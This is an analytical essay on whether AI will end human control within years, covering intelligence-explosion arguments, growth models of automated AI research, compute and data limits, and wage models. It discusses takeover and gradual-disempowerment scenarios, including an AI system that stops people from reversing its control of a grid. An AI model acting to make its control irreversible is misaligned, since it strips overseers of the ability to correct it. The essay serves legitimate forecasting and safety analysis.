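# Is the human era ending soon? The evidence for and against AI displacing human control within years

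## What the claim says and what it depends on

The end of the human era is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace people as the main force directing events. The underlying argument is about sixty years old. The strongest current version is that, if AI progress continues, people will stop directing the economy and scientific research within years rather than decades. Some engineers who build AI and some forecasters with good records believe this. Some economists, psychologists and computer scientists doubt it, often because of the timing.

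The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known early form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His abstract opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

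In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." The thirty years ran out in 2023, but he also gave a wider range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Good had argued that machines would leave human intelligence behind, and Vinge added that people would no longer be in charge. He quoted Good's passage but rejected its comfortable ending, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He admitted that he had only analogies for what the world would look like afterwards, chiefly the rise of humans over other animals. That analogy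 does not explain how control would pass from people to machines, and later writers have had to supply the mechanism.

### What would end

Vinge's abstract doesn't define "human era". *Deep Dive* (2023), a LessWrong forum post commenting on the essay, takes it to mean the period in which people actively shape the world. A tighter definition is more useful for weighing evidence. The human-led era is the period in which people direct the economy, research and government, and in which all three depend on human work and consent. The definition includes dependence because people have little bargaining power if nobody needs their work or consent.

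Discussions of AI displacing human control often conflate four outcomes: AI does most of the work, AI makes most of the consequential decisions, people can no longer reverse this, and people die out. In a national electricity grid, for example, AI does most of the work if it forecasts demand, schedules repairs and balances the load while human managers set its goals. It makes most of the consequential decisions if the managers routinely approve its plans because they cannot judge the plans or because overruling them costs too much. The arrangement becomes irreversible when nobody can run the grid without AI any longer, or when the AI system can stop anyone from trying. Human extinction is a separate outcome, since people could survive for a very long time while relying on a grid they did not control.

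None of these outcomes guarantees the next. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work could still answer to voters and owners, and a country that had handed over most of its decisions might later take them back. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who distinguished between the last two outcomes. He expected humans to be permanently disempowered under a superintelligent AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He thought this much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. The claim about the human era concerns who makes decisions and whether people could take them back. Some authors expect extinction to follow, but Vinge listed it only as "one possibility".

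### Models, agents, compute and benchmarks

Most of the evidence concerns a small number of systems, and a few technical terms recur in it. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes training as a process of several stages in which the model's weights change repeatedly in response to examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Claude. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. It requires chips, electricity and money, so it is a rough measure of how much a developer has put into the model.

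An AI agent is a model equipped to act as well as answer. Given a goal, it can write and run code, search the web or send messages, check the results, and continue for many steps without a person directing each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or track progress. Eryk Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that benchmarks can only assess problems that fit on a test.

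At the end of 2026, AI systems can do some work that no person had managed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November, and the discovery of thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement and can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the testing organisation METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

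### The argument as a chain

The route from systems like these to the end of the human-led era has four steps.

1. AI automates AI research, meaning the coding, the experiments and the choice of ideas that produce better AI systems.
2. That automation speeds up AI progress.
3. The faster progress produces AI that is better than experts at nearly all cognitive work.
4. That AI takes over the direction of the economy and of research.

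Good began with a machine that already surpassed everyone at everything. The modern argument requires only that AI become good at AI research, and the resulting acceleration is supposed to deliver the rest. This loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Reaching SAR would complete the automation of AI research, and the acceleration is then supposed to produce TED-AI.

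The chain could fail at the step where AI automates research. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that human scientists had written but not yet published. Those scientists then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and abandoning an approach that had plainly failed. If that weakness lasts, AI will make human researchers faster without replacing them, and the pace of research will still depend on human judgement.

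Even if AI research is automated, progress might not speed up by much. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), summarises the writer Ramez Naam's argument that AI research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in the automated researchers produces a smaller increase in speed, while the cost of chips and other resources grows exponentially. Smith also gives the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Patel thinks that models will find many easy gains in AI research too, through persistence and wide reading. In growth models, much of this dispute depends on one number, the returns to research effort, which compares the gains from extra research labour with the rising difficulty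 of finding new ideas.

Faster progress might also be uneven. Developers have made their largest recent gains with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In the same METR tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faster progress on checkable tasks could therefore produce AI that is unmatched at programming and mathematics but still mediocre at deciding what a company or ministry should do. That would be a large change, but it would fall short of AI that beats experts at nearly everything.

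Even AI that outperformed humans might not end up in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that caution about safety will slow the adoption of advanced AI, perhaps for decades. Courts, hospitals and armies could keep people making decisions long after AI had become better at it. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and expects advanced AI to spread much faster. Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because it is more about how institutions will respond to AI than about what AI can do.

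### Four likely steps and an unlikely whole

Someone might find every step fairly likely and still reject the conclusion. Take a probability of 0.8 for each step, on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

which is less than an even chance. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the result is sensitive to it. With 0.9 at each step the whole comes to about 0.66, and with 0.7 to about 0.24. Two people who differ only slightly over each step can therefore disagree sharply about the conclusion.

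Each probability in the calculation has to be conditional on the steps before it. TED-AI may look doubtful in 2026 but much less doubtful in a world where AI already runs AI research and progress has sped up. A sceptic who puts today's doubt into every step counts the same doubt several times. Each probability also needs a deadline, because a step that is nearly certain by 2100 may have only an even chance of happening by 2030. The result, 0.41, would be the probability of this route alone, and people could lose control in other ways. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought one of these to a general audience, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. In this process human influence declines step by step, which could happen without any explosive speed-up in AI research.

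### "If progress continues"

The claim is conditional on AI progress continuing, and it does not predict whether governments and companies will allow that. The philosopher David Chalmers made the condition explicit in *The Singularity* (2010), where he set out his version of Good's argument as numbered premises. They run from human-level AI to AI beyond any human and then to AI far beyond that. Each includes the words "absent defeaters", and his examples of defeaters were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A treaty that halted the training of larger models would be active prevention. It would prevent the predicted outcome without making the argument any stronger or weaker.

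A condition of this kind can cover too much. In a commentary on a talk by Chalmers, published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that "absent defeaters" covered anything that might get in the way. An argument protected like that could never be wrong. Chalmers's paper defines a defeater more carefully, as something that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He concedes that resource limits are a borderline case. For the claim about the human era, a workable rule is that a halt counts against the argument unless people chose it. If researchers ran out of good ideas or could not obtain enough chips, that would be evidence that the chain is broken.

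People could choose to halt AI development. Ben Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the leading AI companies to deliberately slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed on, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Vinge argued in 1993 that prohibition could not work, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, state that their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The overall probability that the human-led era ends soon therefore has to include the chance of a halt. If the chain has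 a probability of 0.41 and there is, say, a 0.7 chance that nobody stops it, the overall probability is about 0.29.

### Direction and speed

Williams divides the question in another way, which does not follow the four steps. He identifies three beliefs in what he calls the "superintelligence perspective": that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, that this will quickly yield systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. For example, the claim that AI will do a growing share of AI research is about direction, while the claim that it will do most of it within a few years, and that progress will then accelerate dramatically, is about speed and scale.

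Williams counts himself a sceptic, but he thinks the good sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the change that proponents predict, not on its direction. They give reasons to expect slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so a sceptic has to allow that the proponents may be right about the timing too.

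Chalmers accepted the claim's direction but allowed for a much longer timetable. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 above one half, though his timetable extended to "within centuries," and he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. The present claim allows much less time, because it specifies "within years rather than decades." A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence about direction but weaker evidence about how soon people will stop running companies and laboratories. That timing also depends on how fast AI improves, how much of that improvement AI itself causes, and how quickly institutions hand over their decisions.

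## Growth models of AI systems that improve AI

I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Economists have since put his argument into equations by adapting models of how research raises productivity in ordinary industries. An explosion is one of several possible results. Automated research speeds up AI progress only while the extra research labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If the difficulty rises faster, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

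Much of this work holds the stock of chips fixed and looks at what better software alone could achieve. An improved model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips usually require new factories that take years to build.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much work a model does with a given amount of computing, and let L be the amount of research labour. Most of the literature borrows a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

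growth rate of S ∝ L^λ × S^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. When β is above zero, a constant number of researchers improves the software by a smaller percentage each year.

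While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation removes that limit. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises with S only if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort quadruples software quality. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate.

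Two invented cases show the difference, both with a first doubling of S that takes six months. In the first, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and so on, and the infinite series sums to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. In the second case, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before.

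| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times the last | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | same as the last | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 times the last | 84 months |

The first case is useful only for describing the early doublings, because no real system could complete infinitely many doublings in under four years. The sixth doubling would take three months, about as long as a large training run takes now. By the 39th, when software would already be about 270 billion times better than at the start, a doubling would take less than a day. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments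 to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Progress could still be fast with r below 1. It would slow over time, but its speed when automation was complete could be high. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Models in one test of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models. The leading companies employ thousands. In the bare model with λ at 0.4 and r at 0.8, a thousand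 times more researchers would immediately make progress about 16 times faster, before any feedback.

### Estimates of r

Ramez Naam's September 2026 essay on Noahpinion, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, makes the sceptical argument that Smith summarised, based on diminishing returns and rising costs. Some historical evidence supports it. Chan and colleagues note that maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more researchers. But diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, since progress still accelerates in the first case above, which includes them with β at 0.4. Naam's conclusion holds only if r is below 1, at least once computing costs are included.

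The history of other industries may not carry over to AI, because better AI software directly produces more automated AI researchers, whereas better crops produced more crop scientists only very indirectly. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

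Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, tried to measure r from past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. They measured input by counting published papers in each field, as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Their central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

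Other estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Tadepalli (2026) lists several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess.

Ho and Whitfill are themselves critical of the data. Counting papers in one field misses relevant work from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

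A second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff since late 2022. In natural-logarithm units per year, computing grew by about 1.3, staff by about 0.85 and training efficiency by about 1.1. With computing weighted at two thirds and labour at one third, total research input grew by about 1.15. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of about 0.96. This method avoids the paper counts, but it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used without paying for it. Including that research would probably show slower growth in inputs and so a higher r.

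These estimates could also be too high, because they all come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If many algorithms are like this, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation the model describes.

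### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate what would happen after full automation if nothing else limited research. Each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, this would take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

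This calculation has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The academics include Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with others from Oxford, Cambridge, University College London, British Columbia and Virginia. The rest work at the policy and research organisations GovAI, Forethought, the Foundation for American Innovation, Guidelight and the AI Policy Institute. This range of affiliations makes it hard to dismiss the idea as the enthusiasm of one company or school of thought, but it adds little to the evidence for the number, which rests on the same paper counts.

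The result also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio. An average λ of 1.40 means doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of progress, although economists normally expect duplicated work to keep λ below 1. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay the same, but the tenfold increase would take about 32 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from the arrival of millions of automated researchers.

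### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million new automated researchers would have to share the same chips to run their experiments.

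Ho and Whitfill show how much the need for experiment compute could matter. Suppose research output depends on compute and labour with fixed weights, and compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Doubling labour alone then has only a third of the effect of doubling both. The condition for an explosion becomes r/3 > 1. This adjustment lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues leave the adjustment out of the tenfold calculation and treat compute as a separate obstacle, so their 17-month figure applies only if experiment compute turns out not to be much of a constraint.

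In that version, more labour always helps a little. A harsher assumption is that it stops helping beyond some point. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which a shortage of one input limits output. With a moderate setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. Equal weights on computing and labour give a similar ceiling of 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32. At that ceiling, a year of software progress would still take less than two weeks, but progress could not keep accelerating indefinitely.

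*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the best attempt to measure the trade-off between labour and computing, but it has not settled the question. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version, labour can replace computing. In the other, useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, so labour can hardly replace computing at all, which would prevent an explosion driven by software alone.

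More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also make the largest training runs more powerful, as Chan and colleagues observe. If experiments have to grow along with those runs, the shortage of computing power remains. The dispute is about whether small experiments reveal what will work at large scale. Researchers can already predict the results of some large runs from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might improve those predictions. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

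### Data

AI models learn from text, recordings and examples of people doing tasks, which could also run short. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the stock of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts may struggle to write useful examples for a system that outperforms them.

This problem is more serious if better data caused much of the progress that the models count as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is data progress, including better filtering of web text and large purchases of specialised training material. Filtering mostly helps once, so a million automated researchers would gain little more from text that earlier researchers had already cleaned.

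Developers' main answer to a data shortage is reinforcement learning, which lets models produce their own data by attempting problems that a computer can check. AI research partly suits this method, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could help design new training exercises. In biology, however, feedback often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to keep AI's progress in AI research from spreading to other fields than to stop that progress.

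### Tasks that people still have to do

Even a small amount of human work can hold back an otherwise automated process. Suppose people must still do tasks that took up 10% of the original work time, at the original speed, while AI does everything else s times faster. The total time falls from 1 to 0.1 + 0.9/s, so

speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If AI does its share, 90% of the work, ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 5.3 times faster. If AI works a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the total speed-up could not exceed tenfold, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before. This limit is serious if researchers' judgement remains necessary, since running experiments faster doesn't shorten the time researchers spend deciding which ones to run.

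The cap rises as automation spreads, from tenfold at a human share of 10% to a hundredfold at 1%. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate forever even though AI research is never fully automated, provided the human share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli also allows extra work on some tasks to partly make up for too little work on others. At a human share of 10%, Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution raises the ceiling on research output from ten times the human level to about 370 times. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues concede that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would limit the rest.

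### Long training runs

Some steps in AI development take the same amount of time whether people or AI systems do the research. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a better design for the next model has to wait until it finishes. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this delay, though they do not know how far either can go. Developers can keep improving a finished model through further training and better tools, and more efficient training lets a new model reach a given level of capability sooner.

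Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on this delay. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one improvement and the next one it makes possible. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain could immediately help to produce the next. In reality, the gains come in steps. If each step takes three months, only eight steps fit into two years, and eight finite gains cannot add up to infinite progress.

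In Ord's model, progress can rise without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then, running on the faster computers, double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of any real loop could keep shrinking like that. A model can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, for example, but if the model itself stays the same, those gains will soon run out.

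In this picture, the explosion happens in phases. At first AI capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may become exponential again at a much faster rate. It finally levels off as the system approaches a limit on data, hardware or algorithm design. The second phase matters most for the human-led era because it could compress years of progress into months, even though capability never becomes infinite.

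### Where the 2026 models disagree

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest of the recent models, which also gives the most explosive result. The model links several research sectors, so that a discovery in one raises the productivity of the others. AI also raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research plus only 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks do not change that result if automation advances quickly enough.

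Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each feedback loop is to sustain acceleration. Its rough judgements are about 50% for software improvements alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, since they need factories, machines and electricity. Someone who expects people to lose control within a few years is therefore relying mainly on the software loop, which has the lowest odds.

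Davidson and colleagues describe what happens after software research has become fully automatic. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR try to work out, without assuming full automation, whether the loop of AI improving AI is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or human labour.

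Capability is measured here on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. With rough values of 1 for the return to research and 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, the effect of capability on research productivity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

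Cunningham and colleagues base the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit to engineers was uncertain and perhaps zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The true figure is likely to be below 9%, because people's speed at their own tasks normally rises more than total research output does and, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, the survey answers are probably too high. But they think the figure is rising, since each new point seems to help researchers more than earlier points did. Independent measurements of acceleration at companies such as Anthropic are a better test than these surveys.

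Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects that the basic equation treats all research labour as interchangeable. This would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work it can do with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that still need humans. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

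Capability and efficiency progress each have their own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In a simulation that picked the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges are based on a thin and noisy literature. A firmer finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

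The capability estimate depends on a strong assumption. Tadepalli derives it from AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This works only if length is what makes a task hard for AI. Choosing which hypothesis to test may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, yet agents did it badly in the experiment Salvaggio described. The model also leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments. For both reasons, the 49% may be too generous.

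Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself with the models of mid-2026. Tadepalli examines whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually make it strong enough. Ord disagrees more fundamentally with Davidson and colleagues, whose equations produce infinite growth by a certain date whenever feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Ord attributes this to leaving out the time each round takes. Ord also points out that they measure progress as efficiency, so their equations describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. Since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, Ord considers this something of a lower bound. Tadepalli's argument is a reason for caution about that bound, because a large quantity of labour is of little use if AI still can't do some of the necessary tasks.

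The choice of measure affects the other models too. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. Whether AI progress in general is accelerating can also depend on the scale, so it is risky to infer an explosion from a few points on one index.

AI research might also accelerate without a similar acceleration in much of the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop of AI improving AI needs only the narrow abilities. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. This acceleration could also be brief. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code can only double its speed, and further progress then depends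 on parts of the system that AI may be less able to improve. Ord reaches a similar view through a mathematical argument that even unlimited computing efficiency might not produce a system that does well on tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

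## Economic and political theory of how people would lose control

Even if faster AI research produced AI that outperformed experts at nearly all cognitive work, owners, voters and judges would still have their legal powers. AI systems, or the people who command them, might seize those powers. Economists and political theorists have also described how people could gradually lose influence without any such seizure, as AI made their work unnecessary.

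### Wages when machines can do the same work

Suppose a translation agency pays a person 40 dollars an hour. If an AI system can do the same work for 2 dollars, including the cost of checking it, the agency has little reason to pay a person much more than 2 dollars. A rival that keeps paying 40 has to charge more and loses customers. The translator's wage can stay high only if customers prefer a human, the law requires one, or the translator offers something the machine doesn't. Workers displaced by earlier waves of automation found other jobs, but that solution fails if AI can do those jobs for 2 dollars an hour too.

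In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh model what happens as machines take over more work. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity is how much computing a machine needs to do the task. As technology improves, a threshold moves up the ranking. People or machines can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it.

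Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. In this model, people and machines are substitutes within any task that a machine can do, but the tasks are complements. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs someone to operate, so cheap diagnosis makes surgeons more valuable. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Korinek and Suh write total output as

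Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of task i, Φ describes how tasks are spread across levels of complexity, and A is general productivity. The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and a value below 1 makes the tasks complements. With σ at 0.5 and A at 1, the formula becomes much simpler. If machines can do a share a of the tasks, and people do only the rest, then

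Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1−a)²/L)

where K is the amount of capital (the machines) and L is the number of workers. The table applies this to an invented economy with nine units of capital and one worker. The wage is what a little extra labour would add to output.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
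| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation at first more than quadruples the wage, because machines make the remaining human tasks scarce. The wage then falls back to its starting level even though a tenth of the tasks still require people. By that point there are enough workers for those tasks, and any extra worker competes directly with machines. So the existence of jobs that AI can't do doesn't show that wages will hold up.

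More capital can postpone the fall in wages. With 99 units of capital instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation becomes complete, more capital no longer raises the wage. The wage in the example is then 1 however many machines there are, even though 99 units of capital raise output to 100.

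Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the one closest to past experience, some tasks always remain too complex to automate, and wages rise forever. In two others, machines can do everything, within 20 years in one and within five in the other, and wages collapse before automation is complete. In the fourth, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which restates the four scenarios, notes that wages eventually start growing again.

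Which future is right depends largely on whether people will always have work left to do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work on automation Korinek and Suh build on, stress that new technology creates tasks for workers as well as destroying old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that a new job usually recombines old abilities. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI models) was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which machines might learn. This is a good reason not to count on new occupations indefinitely. But we can't infer from it when machines will have all the abilities that jobs require. Some may come much later than others, as suggested by the agents that handled research engineering well but chose hypotheses badly.

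### Growth when labour can be manufactured

In an ordinary economy, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to use them. If machines can also replace the people, the company can spend its profits on more machines to do the work, which earns more profits. If $100 worth of machines earns $30 a year after running costs and wear, and the owners reinvest $20 of that, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years.

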